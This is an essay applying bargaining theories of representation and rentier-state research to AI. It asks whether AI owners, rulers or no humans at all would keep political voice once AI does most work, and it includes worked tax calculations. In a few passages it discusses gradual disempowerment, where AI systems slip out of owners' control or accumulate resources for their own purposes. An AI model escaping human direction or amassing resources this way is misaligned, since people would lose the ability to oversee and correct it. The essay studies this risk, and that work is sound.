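# Do bargaining theories of representation predict that AI owners gain political voice, or that all humans lose it?

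## Two predictions about who keeps a political voice

Most states today depend on their people. Wages and spending supply much of the tax revenue, and citizens staff the army, the police and the civil service. Many political scientists and historians think this dependence is one reason governments listen to their populations. If AI systems did most of the paid work, and machines did most of the fighting and policing, the government's revenue would come from taxes on the companies that own the AI, or from the profits of state-owned AI. Who could still make such a government listen?

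According to bargaining theories of representation, rulers concede a say in government to those who hold resources the rulers need and cannot simply take. If AI becomes the resource that matters, that say should pass to AI owners, meaning the people and firms with legal title to AI systems, to the computing hardware they run on, or to the profits they earn. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) draw on the same theories in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they argue that humans in general could lose their influence over the state, and they make no exception for owners.

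### The bargain

Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, sets out the bargaining model in order to attack it. In this model, a ruler lacks some resource, usually because of a war, and the people who control it can refuse to hand it over. The ruler therefore grants them rights and a place in government in exchange for their cooperation. The standard example is medieval England, where kings who wanted money for their wars made concessions to the barons, and later to clergy, gentry and townsmen. Boucoyannis quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued, roughly, that English monarchs had to concede more than French ones because they bargained from a weaker position.

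The logic fits in one line. Let R be what a group contributes when it cooperates. Let S be what the ruler could extract from the same group by force, after paying the collectors and losing whatever people manage to hide. Let C be what a concession costs the ruler in freedom of action. Conceding pays when

R − S > C.

If merchants would pay a king 100 willingly (R) but only 60 under duress (S), he gains by granting them any say that costs him less than 40. The bargain can break down in two ways. The merchants may run out of things the king wants, so that R and S both fall towards zero. Or the king may get better at taking things by force, so that S rises towards R and he no longer needs their consent.

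In fiscal-contract theory, the resource is tax revenue. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that governments in search of revenue may defer to taxpayers' policy preferences, and that taxpayers with mobile assets benefit most. In bellicist theory, the resources are the soldiers, weapons and credit that rulers need for war. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argued that popular resistance to coercion used to obtain these resources forced power holders to accept limits on their own conduct. The two theories overlap a good deal. Boucoyannis, in *Medieval Institutions*, points out that most fiscal versions treat war as the outside shock that creates the need for taxes, and that the exchange is mainly with social elites.

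In the textbook cases, the king bargained with barons and merchants, while most of the population had no vote. Boucoyannis complains that scholars often confuse representation with democracy, although representative assemblies in the main European countries came centuries before universal suffrage. If AI led to a world in which only a few rich asset holders could influence the government, that world would therefore be close to the case bargaining theory began with.

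The theory extends to ordinary citizens only with the further claim that rulers came to need them as well as the rich. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the literature on why elites gave up their monopoly of power. The reasons he finds include the need for large civilian armies, the need for taxes to pay for wars, and the growing value of an educated workforce. He expects automation to weaken these reasons and, in doing so, to help autocrats. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 blog post, adds strikes to these reasons, because industrialisation gathered workers in cities and in organisations that could do harm by stopping work. Strikes work by cutting production, so they lose their force if output barely drops when people walk out.

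This history is not settled. Von Knebel's paper reviews other people's studies, and he admits it is unclear whether economic growth causes democracy or the reverse. The blog post presents its account as a hypothesis and acknowledges that no single accepted theory explains which of these developments caused democracy. It also acknowledges that today's heavy investment in AI does not show that workers have already become economically irrelevant. The whole argument still depends on the assumption that they will.

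### From bargaining to disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a long series of ordinary improvements in AI could do damage comparable to a powerful system suddenly seizing control, as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state. Their conference version is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and "humanity" there refers to all humans.

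Their argument rests on a distinction between explicit and implicit ways that people control large institutions. Explicit controls include voting and consumer choice. Implicit control arises because an institution that depends on human participation has to take some account of what humans want, even if no rule requires it. They argue that AI weakens both, and that the loss of implicit control is easier to miss because it can happen while every formal right remains in place.

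The paper's section on states cites Tilly, Levi and research on rentier states, which live mainly on income that doesn't come from taxing the population, such as oil revenue. The section applies this work to tax, security and law. A government that lives on taxes from human work has a reason to keep its people healthy, schooled and reasonably content, and it loses much of that reason if AI brings in the revenue. A government that relies on human soldiers and police has to consider that they may refuse orders, a check that automated forces would remove. In law, politicians might still make decisions in name while AI systems advise them on what to pass, draft the text and tell them what the existing law is.

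Tax and security fit the bargaining model closely. Citizens contribute less, so the government has less reason to give them a political voice in exchange for their cooperation. The point about law is different. A politician who relies on an AI adviser keeps his office but becomes less able to use it, without losing bargaining power to anyone. Whether the loss of political voice extends from citizens to all humans depends largely on how far relying on AI could weaken politicians in this way.

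*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes only the fiscal half of the argument. It reasons that states will lose their incentive to look after citizens once they draw most of their revenue from AI capital, and proposes that legislators pass a tax on AI use before that happens. As evidence, it cites oil producers including Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. Saudi citizens cannot elect a national legislature, but that is a separate problem from poverty.

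### A pensioner with no say

The government of a rich state without elections might give a pensioner a good flat, free medical care and a payment that goes up every year. Her welfare is high, but she has no representation, because nobody sits in any public body on her behalf. She also has no influence, because she could do nothing if officials decided to halve the payment.

Suppose the government lets her vote for an assembly and then ignores its decisions. She has gained representation but still has no influence. Something similar existed in medieval England. The Crown summoned representatives of towns and counties to Parliament more systematically from the 1290s, but at that stage, as Boucoyannis describes it, they merely assented to what others had already agreed. The head of a large AI company might have influence without representation, if he has no seat in any assembly but a minister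 calls him before drafting a bill.

Political voice is the ability to change what a government does, whether through formal representation or informal influence. The executive has it, but the pensioner does not, with or without her assembly and regardless of the size of her pension.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence while living well, possibly much better than they do now. In absolute disempowerment, they lose even the ability to secure basic needs and freedoms. The pensioner is relatively disempowered for as long as the payments arrive. But the payments depend on people who do not need her, and if those people lost interest, she would have no way to object as her situation worsened. Both terms describe how much people have lost, not who has gained. A comfortable population without a say could be living under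 a few billionaires, a dictator, or AI systems that no human directs.

### Four possible outcomes

At least four outcomes are possible, and an argument for one of them can easily pass for an argument for another.

1. Voice passes to AI owners. The government needs their taxes or their machines and cannot run the machines without them, so owners obtain roughly what barons and merchants once did.
2. Rulers escape everyone's leverage. The state owns the AI, or can seize it cheaply, and so has to bargain with neither citizens nor firms. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the danger: even if AI reliably does what its operators want, the result could be states unaccountable to their citizens and more stable and totalitarian than any before them.
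3. Citizens keep their voice. Elections, courts or public ownership continue to bind the government even though it could manage without most people's work.
4. All humans lose influence. No human group, AI owners and officials included, can still steer the economy or the state.

If owners gain the voice that others lose, or if rulers stop depending on everyone else, the result is power concentration: a small group of humans holds most political and economic power. The two cases may differ little for someone with no shares and no office, but they differ greatly in bargaining theory, because owners and rulers bargain against each other. An AI company might supply half of a government's revenue, which makes R enormous, and still get nothing in return if the government could take over the data centres and keep them running, because S would then be nearly as large as R. Predictions about "elites"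 in general overlook whether the government could do this, which determines which elite gains power.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment partly by noting that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is reasonable as a description of the law, since automation does not repeal the right to vote. But according to bargaining theories, rulers granted that right, and continue to honour it, for a reason. Pointing to the right itself does not show that it would survive when the reason is gone.

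One outcome can also follow the other. Owners might gain a great deal of influence for a decade or two and then lose it. Evidence that AI companies are getting what they want from governments would therefore count against the prediction that owners and everyone else lose influence at the same time, but it would not refute the prediction that all humans eventually lose it.

### Who gains when citizens lose

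If citizens contribute less to the state, somebody or something else is contributing more, and bargaining theory implies that leverage should shift to that contributor. The theory therefore seems to predict a winner, so it is odd, on the face of it, to conclude from it that all humans lose political voice.

Tom Davidson raises this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He describes his notes as very rough, written after a couple of days with the paper, but the point does not depend on detail. He accepts that states lose an incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no economic value, but he sees this as a way for a "relatively small number of capital owners, business executives and government officials" to gain power. He reasons similarly about the economy. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, and the owners of capital are human. Most people could therefore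 end up with very little influence while humans were still in charge.

Davidson's argument applies only if the AI is not misaligned. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what a specified person, group or institution wants. In his argument, it is chiefly what the heads of government and of the leading AI companies want. These leaders would have truthful and very capable assistants to warn them if they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He finds it hard to see, concretely, how they would all be pushed aside.

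Kulveit and colleagues do argue that power could pass to AI systems themselves, not only to a small group of people. Their claim requires owners to lose control of their machines, a premise that the fiscal and military theories do not supply. Owners might lose control because they depend on advice they cannot check, or because competition punishes anyone who slows down to keep humans in charge. The bargaining model does suggest how to tell whether this has happened, since it gives leverage to whoever can withhold the resource. Owners have that leverage as long as they can switch their systems off or direct them elsewhere. If neither they nor the government could do so any longer, legal title would give owners nothing to bargain with.

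## Revenue: why a government listens to those who can withhold it

Governments tax almost everyone but consult only some of the people they tax. A medieval peasant had no say in how the king spent his taxes, while a wool merchant might get a hearing. Fiscal-contract theory explains the difference by what each could do if the king's terms were bad. The peasant could not take his field elsewhere, but the merchant could ship his money abroad or stop trading. The merchant therefore had an exit option, meaning that he could move, hide or withhold the asset the king wanted to tax.

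AI owners can move their profits abroad overnight, as the merchant could, but they resemble the peasant in that they cannot quickly move their data centres.

### How mobile taxpayers gain influence

Bates and Lien turned this idea into an economic model, with the rise of parliaments in Western Europe in mind. In the model, a government needs revenue and can tax several groups. When the tax rate goes up, the groups' taxable income shrinks by different amounts. Land can't be moved, so a landowner has little choice but to pay. But some merchants will use another port, hide part of the cargo or put their money into something untaxed. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of the tax base.

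In their working paper, people differ in their ability to "employ the market to defect from the tax-levying state". Merchants who defect this way don't have to rebel or even complain. They make ordinary business decisions, and the treasury collects less as a result.

The government can react by taxing the merchants lightly and taxing people who cannot leave more heavily. Or it can make the merchants more willing to pay by adopting policies they want, such as protection for their ships. Deferring to the landowners would bring in little extra money, because they would pay anyway.

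Bates and Lien thought the model helped explain the limits of democracy as well as its origins. It uses standard economics to explore themes from Marxist writing, especially how some groups of private owners can gain control over public policy. The mechanism that helped merchants offers very little to a labourer who has to work where he lives. Boucoyannis disputes the history, partly because holders of mobile capital in poor agrarian societies had neither the most resources nor the most power to resist a king.

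Levi, in *Of Rule and Revenue*, takes a wider view of bargaining power. Rulers try to collect as much as they can, and their success depends on who controls economic, military and political resources. Bargaining power can come from movable wealth, but also from having soldiers, as a baron might, or from being a faction whose support the ruler needs against a rival. Levi also argued that rulers rely on "quasi-voluntary" compliance, in which people choose to pay because they think the government keeps its promises and others are paying too, although they know it may punish them if they don't. A concession can therefore raise revenue even from people who will never emigrate, because they can still work less, report less or pay late. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* summarises the prediction that rulers will provide people without these bargaining resources with few public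 goods and govern them more by coercion.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how automation could change whom a revenue-seeking government wants to please. The figures are hypothetical.

Suppose a group would have a taxable income of Y if the tax rate were zero. At a tax rate of t, it still has a taxable income of Y(1 − t)^e. The exponent e measures responsiveness. If e is zero, the group's taxable income stays the same whatever the rate, and the larger e is, the more of it disappears as the rate rises. The government collects

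tY(1 − t)^e.

A higher tax rate brings in more from each unit of income but leaves less income to tax. Revenue peaks where 1/t = e/(1 − t), so the revenue-maximising rate is t = 1/(1 + e).

Suppose workers have an income of 60 and an e of 0.25. The government collects the most from them at a rate of 1/1.25, or 80%. Their taxable income is then 60 × 0.2^0.25, or about 40.1, and the government collects about 32.1. Suppose AI owners have an income of 40 and an e of 3, because they can easily move profits abroad. The government collects the most from them at a rate of 25%. Their taxable income is then 40 × 0.75³, or about 16.9, and the government collects about 4.2. The owners' income is two-thirds of the workers', but they pay about an eighth as much tax.

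Suppose the government can offer each group a policy it wants. If workers get theirs, they work more and hide less income, and their e falls to 0.1. If owners get theirs, they keep more of their profits in the country, and their e falls to 1. The government then sets the best tax rate for the new e. Automation changes only the incomes, lowering workers' income to 10 and raising owners' income to 90.

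| Group | Income | Revenue without the concession | Revenue with the concession | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before automation | 60 | 32.10 (rate 80%) | 42.92 (rate 91%) | 10.82 |
| AI owners before automation | 40 | 4.22 (rate 25%) | 10.00 (rate 50%) | 5.78 |
| Workers after automation | 10 | 5.35 (rate 80%) | 7.15 (rate 91%) | 1.80 |
| AI owners after automation | 90 | 9.49 (rate 25%) | 22.50 (rate 50%) | 13.01 |

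If the government can please only one group, it should choose the workers before automation and the owners afterwards. The government's gain from winning a group over corresponds to R − S in the bargaining model, so it is also the most freedom of action the government would give up to do so.

The government also becomes poorer, because income has moved from people who can hardly avoid tax to people who can avoid it easily. Without any concessions, it collects 36.3 before automation and 14.8 afterwards, although total income is 100 both times.

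Owners overtake workers because they have become richer, not because they are more mobile. For each unit of income, a concession to workers raises about 0.18 in extra revenue and a concession to owners only about 0.14, so the government starts to prefer the owners only when they earn just over 55% of all income. Extreme mobility would weaken the owners' position. If their e started at 10 and a concession halved it to 5, the government would gain only 2.9 from them after automation, because it could tax very little of their income either way. More mobile taxpayers may get better terms when they bargain, as Bates and Lien argue, but their mobility doesn't always make the government more eager to bargain with them.

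The example makes several strong assumptions. The government cares only about revenue and taxes each group at whatever rate raises the most, which is why the rates for workers look absurd. Total income stays the same, and the state owns none of the AI. The most important assumption is how much each concession reduces e. If owners accepted a friendly policy but kept moving as much profit abroad as before, the government would gain nothing by pleasing them.

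### What is left to tax

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out the most that a government could raise from taxing wages as capital takes over production. Capital here includes AI systems and the machines they run on. Let α be capital's share of income, so that workers earn 1 − α, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their working hours in response to tax. Maximum revenue from the labour tax, as a share of output, is

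(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

If ε is 0.25 and labour earns 60% of income, a tax on wages can raise at most about 52% of output. If labour earns 10%, the maximum is just under 10%. As capital's share tends to one, the maximum tends to zero, because the tax can never raise more than the wages. The derivation assumes a standard Cobb–Douglas production function and holds the capital stock and the consumption tax constant. The revenue-maximising rate is 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), slightly higher than the formula in the worked example would give. The rate is higher because hourly wages rise when people work fewer hours and labour becomes scarcer, which makes up for part of the lost revenue.

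The result is about shares of output. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that AI able to replace most labour would probably make the economy much larger, so workers' earnings could rise or fall in absolute terms. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell to 10%, workers in the worked example would earn 100 instead of 60, and a concession to them would be worth 18 instead of 10.8. If the concession cost no more than before, the government would have more reason to listen to workers than it has today.

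Workers could still lose their voice if owners wanted the opposite policy. Owners would earn 900 in this larger economy, and a concession to them would be worth 130, so the government could give up far more revenue than it gained by pleasing workers. Owners could easily oppose workers on how strictly to regulate AI, but they might not care much about the school curriculum. A falling labour share therefore predicts that workers lose when owners oppose what they want, not that they lose influence over everything.

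Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages in which the government could replace taxes on wages. In the first, AI does most of the work but humans still buy most of what the economy produces, so the government can tax consumption. A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, because people eventually spend both. By their rough calculation, the United States could raise all its present tax revenue from a consumption tax of about 37.5%. They would tax AI services sold to households, including robot services and tokens, the small units in which companies measure a model's output. At this stage they would mostly avoid taxing the computing hardware and AI services that firms use in production, because that would discourage investment.

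In the second stage, much of the economy's output no longer reaches human consumers. AI systems may be accumulating resources for their own purposes, or a few owners may already have everything they want to buy and reinvest the rest. The government then has to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate depends only on how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and is about 4%. In one example where people are less willing to trade present for future consumption and AI capital grows quickly, it is about 11%.

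These results describe what a government should do if it wants to make people better off, but they don't address whether taxpayers would let it. The clearest case is an economy with no labour income, where the model implies that the government could bring everyone's consumption close to equality by taxing purchases at extremely high rates and paying everyone the same amount. Korinek and Lockwood list practical obstacles, such as evasion, administrative costs and people making things at home. But under bargaining theory, the wealthy owners who would lose most from such a tax also have the most leverage. The 4% rate in the second-stage model applies to an AI entity that spends the same proportion of its resources whatever the tax rate and has no other country to move to.

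A government can remove one of a company's exit options by changing what it taxes. A company may be able to avoid a tax on profits by reporting them in a low-tax country, but it can avoid a tax on what customers buy only by giving up those customers. A consumption tax might therefore raise money from the AI industry while weakening its owners' bargaining position. This works less well if most customers live on government payments, because taxing their purchases mostly returns the government's own money. The government still has to find someone else to fund the payments.

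### From paying to having a say

"AI owners will pay most of the tax, so they will gain a political voice" sounds like a single step. It needs at least six premises:

1. The government needs tax revenue.
2. AI owners receive most of the income that it could tax.
3. Owners can withhold much of this income without losing more than they save.
4. The government cannot prevent this cheaply through force, better enforcement or agreements with other governments.
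5. Owners will pay more if they have a say than if they don't.
6. The extra revenue is worth more to the government than the freedom of action it gives up.

Automation supports the claim that owners will receive most of the taxable income, but it does little to establish the rest of the argument that they will gain political voice. A state that owned the AI might hardly need taxes, and how much tax AI companies pay today is a separate factual question.

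Paying a lot of tax can even be a sign of weak bargaining power. In the worked example, workers supply 88% of the government's revenue before automation, at a tax rate of 80%, because they can do little to avoid it. The government still gains by making concessions to them, but only because they would cheat less on their taxes or work more in return. If nothing could change their taxable income, they would pay the full amount anyway, and the government would have no financial reason to listen to them.

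In Wiens's (2013) model in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, citizens' bargaining strength depends on how much the ruler needs their support and on whether their threat to withdraw it is credible. The threat is credible if withholding support would leave them no worse off than cooperating. A government may need the support of an AI company that pays a large part of the national budget, but the company's threat to withhold the money isn't credible if it can only stop paying by closing a profitable business.

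Better enforcement can remove a credible threat. Suppose several governments agree to tax AI profits wherever companies report them, and this alone reduces the owners' e from 3 to 1. After automation, the government in the example would collect 22.5 from owners without conceding anything. The owners would pay more than twice as much as before and lose their bargaining position.

There is also a free-rider problem. In the example, the concession leads the government to tax owners at 50% instead of 25%. Each company would like the friendly policy to continue, but it benefits whether or not it pays its share, so it could support the policy in public and keep moving profits abroad. A few large companies may find it easier to watch one another than millions of workers would. This may matter because, in Levi's account, people are more willing to pay when they can see others paying. Even so, companies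 that compete fiercely for customers might not cooperate on tax.

Owners may also get something narrower than the representation that merchants and barons won. Wiens argues that a ruler who depends on a small group can keep its loyalty most cheaply with private benefits, such as monopoly rights, public jobs and opportunities for corruption. As the group grows, policies that benefit everyone become a better way to win support. For AI owners, the private benefit might be a government contract, cheap electricity or an exemption from a safety rule. An owner who can obtain such favours has some political voice, but it may not extend beyond his own business. Some mobile owners will get only a low tax rate, as they do in the example before any concession, with no say over anything else.

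### What an AI company can move

A trained AI model is a set of computer files. Its owner can copy them to another country in hours and keep using the originals, which a merchant shipping wool could not do. Profits can also move without any machine moving. If a foreign subsidiary owns the rights to the model, the domestic company can pay it large licence fees, which reduce the profits that the domestic government can tax. Engineers can move too, but more slowly, because they have families and homes.

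A company cannot easily move a data centre's building, cooling system or grid connection. It could ship the chips abroad, but this would take time and leave the building idle. So the company can avoid a tax on profits more easily than a tax on data centres, much as the merchant can move money but the peasant cannot move a field.

This comparison depends on whether the owner has already invested. Suppose a company expects a planned data centre to earn 12 a year after running costs, and needs 10 a year to justify building it. If it expects a yearly tax of more than 2, it will build elsewhere. Once the data centre is running, the company has already spent the construction money, so it will keep the site open at any tax below 12, because closing it would bring in nothing. Economists call the extra 10 that can now be taxed a quasi-rent, meaning income that the owner needed in order to invest but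 does not need in order to keep operating.

A government might therefore promise a low tax and raise it once construction is finished. Companies know this and have good reason to demand protection before they build, when their leverage is greatest. A minister's promise may not be enough. They may want a binding contract or a lasting say over tax policy, and a government that badly wants the investment may agree.

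In *Redistributive Policy, Political Incentives, and Factor Mobility in a Dynamic Context*, Wildasin (2011) models an open economy in which resources respond gradually to taxes and transfers. These policies create quasi-rents for the owners of mobile resources, but only until the adjustment is complete, and the speed of adjustment affects how strongly owners want to influence policy. An AI company with half its equipment still in a country would care far more about who governed it than a company that could leave at once and at no cost.

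Data centres are also less permanent than they look. Korinek and Lockwood warn against confusing truly fixed resources, such as land and radio spectrum, with capital that only appears fixed in the short run. A government can tax land heavily without reducing the amount of land, but if it heavily taxes capital that needs replacing, companies will be less willing to replace it. Much of a data centre's value lies in its chips, which become outdated within a few years. The company then decides whether to refit the site or build elsewhere, which gives it back some bargaining power.

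An AI company's leverage over a government depends on where else the company can build. If many countries have spare electricity and welcome data centres, its threat to build elsewhere is credible. If only a few places can supply enough power, the governments that control the grid connections can take a larger share of the profits without driving the company away.

A company's threat to leave is also weaker when it has rivals. Suppose five firms sell similar AI models and one threatens to leave over a proposed tax. If it goes, its customers can switch to the other four, which will earn most of the income it gives up and pay tax on it, so the government depends on the industry but not on that company. The threat is far more serious if all five act together, or if one model is so much better than the rest that customers would follow it abroad.

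Korinek and Lockwood expect that AI markets may become concentrated and produce large monopoly profits. In principle these profits are ideal to tax, because the company would go on producing even if the government took nearly all of them. But a monopolist is harder to replace. If it can run its model from another country and the government has no comparable system to put in the empty data centre, the monopolist may be the taxpayer best able to refuse.

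## Who owns the revenue source: private firms, the state or the public

In the bargaining model, the king has to ask the merchant for money because the merchant owns it. If the king owned the ships and the wool, he could keep the proceeds without asking anyone. The rulers of oil states are in roughly that position, and writers on AI often use those states to predict what happens to citizens once a government no longer depends on their taxes. The comparison fits fiscal-contract theory less neatly than it seems to, because a government that depends on private AI companies for revenue has to tax them, and they may want something in return.

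### How oil money frees a ruler

The usual definition of a rentier state comes from Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). Rent here means income from owning something scarce, rather than from working or taking risks. In a rentier state, rent dominates the economy and comes from abroad, only a few people help to produce it, and the government receives most of it. The Arab oil states of the time fitted this definition closely. Oil supplied more than 90% of their budget revenue, but no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force worked in producing and distributing it.

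Because foreign buyers pay the government directly, it has little need to tax its own people, and Beblawi argues that people who pay virtually no tax demand much less of a say. The government also has money to hand out, which buys loyalty. Giacomo Luciani, who edited the volume *The Rentier State* with Beblawi, called such countries allocation states because their governments mainly distribute income from abroad. He contrasted them with production states, whose governments are funded by the domestic economy.

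Rich people also lose leverage when a ruler no longer depends on their wealth. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait had the government buy land from notable families at prices that, according to Beblawi, bore hardly any relation to its market value. Gulf governments also required foreign companies to sell through local agents, so a family could make a fortune from the right to import one make of car. These families did very well, but their wealth depended on the ruler. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the traditional merchants. In the bargaining model, R had collapsed because the merchants had little to offer that the ruler lacked.

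Ross quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who saw little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. If Waterbury is right, oil must have kept Gulf citizens quiet in some way other than by keeping taxes low, perhaps through the handouts or better-funded police.

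### Revenue still comes from someone

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the rentier mechanism to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay series from 2025. They argue that general-purpose AI will resemble oil more than the steam engine, because developing it takes enormous capital and a few companies and governments will control it. In their account, governments and firms that live on AI income will gain nothing from paying for ordinary people's schools, wages or welfare, and will stop doing so. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and because it takes people to manage the oil money and guard the wells.

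Kulveit and colleagues use the comparison more briefly but add a point about redistribution. If a government responds to mass unemployment by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, citizens lose their old leverage as taxpayers, and the government gains leverage over them because they need the payments.

In both accounts, the government has the money. Drago and Laine write that states will tax AI companies more as the companies grow, but say little about what the companies might demand in exchange. Part of the problem is that their term "powerful actors" covers both governments and corporations. The term is adequate for describing what ordinary people lose, but it obscures what governments and corporations could extract from each other. Under bargaining theory, the companies that supply the revenue should gain a political voice unless the government can take the money without their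 agreement.

The same problem affects the warning sign that Drago and Laine propose. They report that in 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They compare this with the share of revenue that comes from oil in Norway (about 30%) and Saudi Arabia (75%), and from mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo (about a third). They think the intelligence curse will be taking hold when other countries' budgets look more like these. But two governments with identical budget figures could have nearly opposite balances of power with their revenue sources. A government that gets 75% of its revenue from its own oil company can do as it likes with the money, while a government that gets 75% from five private AI companies may be unable to pay its police if those companies leave.

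Ross reasons that Beblawi's definition of a rentier state covers mineral exporters but not crop exporters, because crops employ many people and the income goes mostly to private growers instead of the state. AI resembles oil in employing few people for the income it earns, but where private companies own it, they receive the income first, as growers do.

Beblawi also required that the rent come from abroad. He argued that rent earned at home cannot last without a productive domestic economy to pay it, and that such an economy contains a productive class of people. A country that sells AI services abroad could meet his definition, but one whose AI companies sell mainly to domestic businesses would not, as long as people still did much of the work in those businesses. If AI did that work too, the country could have a productive economy without a productive class, a possibility Beblawi had no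 reason to consider in 1987.

### Does ownership make a difference?

Ross tested whether oil hinders democracy, using data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He found that states that relied more on oil were less democratic, after controlling for other influences such as income and Islam. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and for other minerals.

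Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this kind of result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil-rich countries may have been autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, so comparing them with other countries proves little. They assembled much longer historical series and tested whether each country became less democratic as its reliance on resources grew. They found no such tendency, and in many of their tests more resource income went with slightly more democracy.

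Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), reanalysing their data and arguing that the long series mixed two different periods. For much of the twentieth century, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments captured that profit in the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely only after this change. On their reading, oil helped autocrats stay in power only once the state received the income.

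This fits the ownership argument well, but it doesn't separate the effect of ownership from the effect of price. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, so governments were taking a larger share of a much more valuable resource, and either change could have helped them stay in power. The reply accepts that Haber and Menaldo's finding is about right for the decades before the 1970s, so it doesn't support the view that oil has always been bad for democracy.

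The most direct work on ownership is by Jones Luong and Weinthal (2012), two political scientists who studied the oil and gas states of the former Soviet Union. In *The Myth of the Resource Curse*, the closing chapter of their book *Oil is Not a Curse*, they point out that earlier researchers treated state ownership as a fixed feature of oil-rich countries because they mostly studied the late 1960s to the early 1990s. A wave of nationalisation had begun in the early 1960s, and less than a decade later states owned more than three-quarters of the petroleum sectors in the developing world. Ross's sample begins in 1971, so his result is largely about oil that governments already owned.

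The Soviet successor states offered a better comparison because they inherited similar institutions and then made different choices. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept their oil and gas under state ownership and control. Azerbaijan kept ownership but let foreign companies run much of the production, Kazakhstan sold to foreign investors, and Russia sold mostly to Russians. Jones Luong and Weinthal followed the five countries from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s and found that ownership helped explain why their tax and public spending systems diverged. A ministry that controls the oil company can take what it needs informally, whereas a private company and a tax office deal at arm's length and can both gain from clear written rules. In an earlier article, Weinthal and Jones Luong recommended private domestic ownership for some countries, arguing that it would encourage institutions able to constrain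 their leaders.

The study covers only five countries, and their governments chose who would own the oil. A leader who already faced strong rivals might have had to sell them the oil and accept limits on taxation, in which case the rivals would explain both the private ownership and the limits. The study also measures tax institutions, and a country can have a sound tax code even if most people have no political say.

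Private owners got their best result in Russia, but it gave them little protection. *Contra Coercion* (2004), also by Jones Luong and Weinthal, describes Russia's new tax code as a mutually beneficial exchange between the government and the oil companies, rather than the work of a strong leader or of companies that had captured the state. This is very close to what fiscal-contract theory predicts. In October 2003, however, the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos. They then made enormous tax claims against the company, and by the end of 2004 its main production business had passed to the state company Rosneft.

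Even then the state did not take everything by force. Yorke, in a thesis on state-led takeovers in Putin's Russia, found that institutional limits led the state to prefer negotiated takeovers to purely coercive ones, and that some of the companies went to new private owners. The original owners could still bargain, but only over the terms on which they lost their companies. Treisman, in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, had argued that oil was unlikely to do much political harm there, partly because most of the industry remained privately owned. Russia's later turn to harsher dictatorship may have had other causes, so it doesn't prove him wrong about oil, but it does show that widespread private ownership was a weak defence for owners who could not move their oilfields.

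### What Norway tests

Norway is the standard counterexample to the claim that resource income must ruin a democracy. In Ross's figures, mostly for 1995, fuel exports were worth 13.5% of Norway's GDP, between Syria's 15% and Iran's 12%. The Norwegian state takes most of the income by owning about two-thirds of the country's largest oil company and taxing oilfield profits at 78%. Ownership alone would suggest that Norway is a rentier state, but its citizens can vote their government out.

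Drago and Laine attribute this to institutions that existed before the oil. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who pointed out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and an active press. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states already fairly democratic did not. Norway saves its oil income in a public fund that Drago and Laine value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

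The timing is encouraging for today's democracies because they have elections, courts and tax offices in place before any AI revenue arrives. A government in Canada or Germany that wanted to spend this revenue without consent would first have to get around those institutions, whereas Kuwait's ruler faced far fewer obstacles to spending oil revenue in 1950.

But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Much of the rest comes from taxing people who work and spend, so the government would be in serious trouble without their cooperation. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a very large windfall, but it is hard to tell how much this is due to its good institutions and how much to its continuing need for taxpayers. It is much weaker evidence about a democracy whose government could do without most of its people's money, a position no long-established democracy has yet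 been in.

### Four ways to own AI

Suppose a country's AI companies earn 100 a year in profit, and most people earn too little to tax. The figures below are invented to show how the answer changes with ownership.

If private firms own the AI and can move profits abroad or build their next data centres elsewhere, their owners gain a political voice, much as Russia's oil companies did when they negotiated the tax code. If the government collects 20 when the firms dislike its policies and 45 when they like them, it would give up as much as 25 worth of freedom of action to please them. Other citizens benefit only where their interests overlap with the owners'. A company that fears confiscation may want independent courts, which can also help a tenant or a journalist, but it has no particular reason to want generous pensions.

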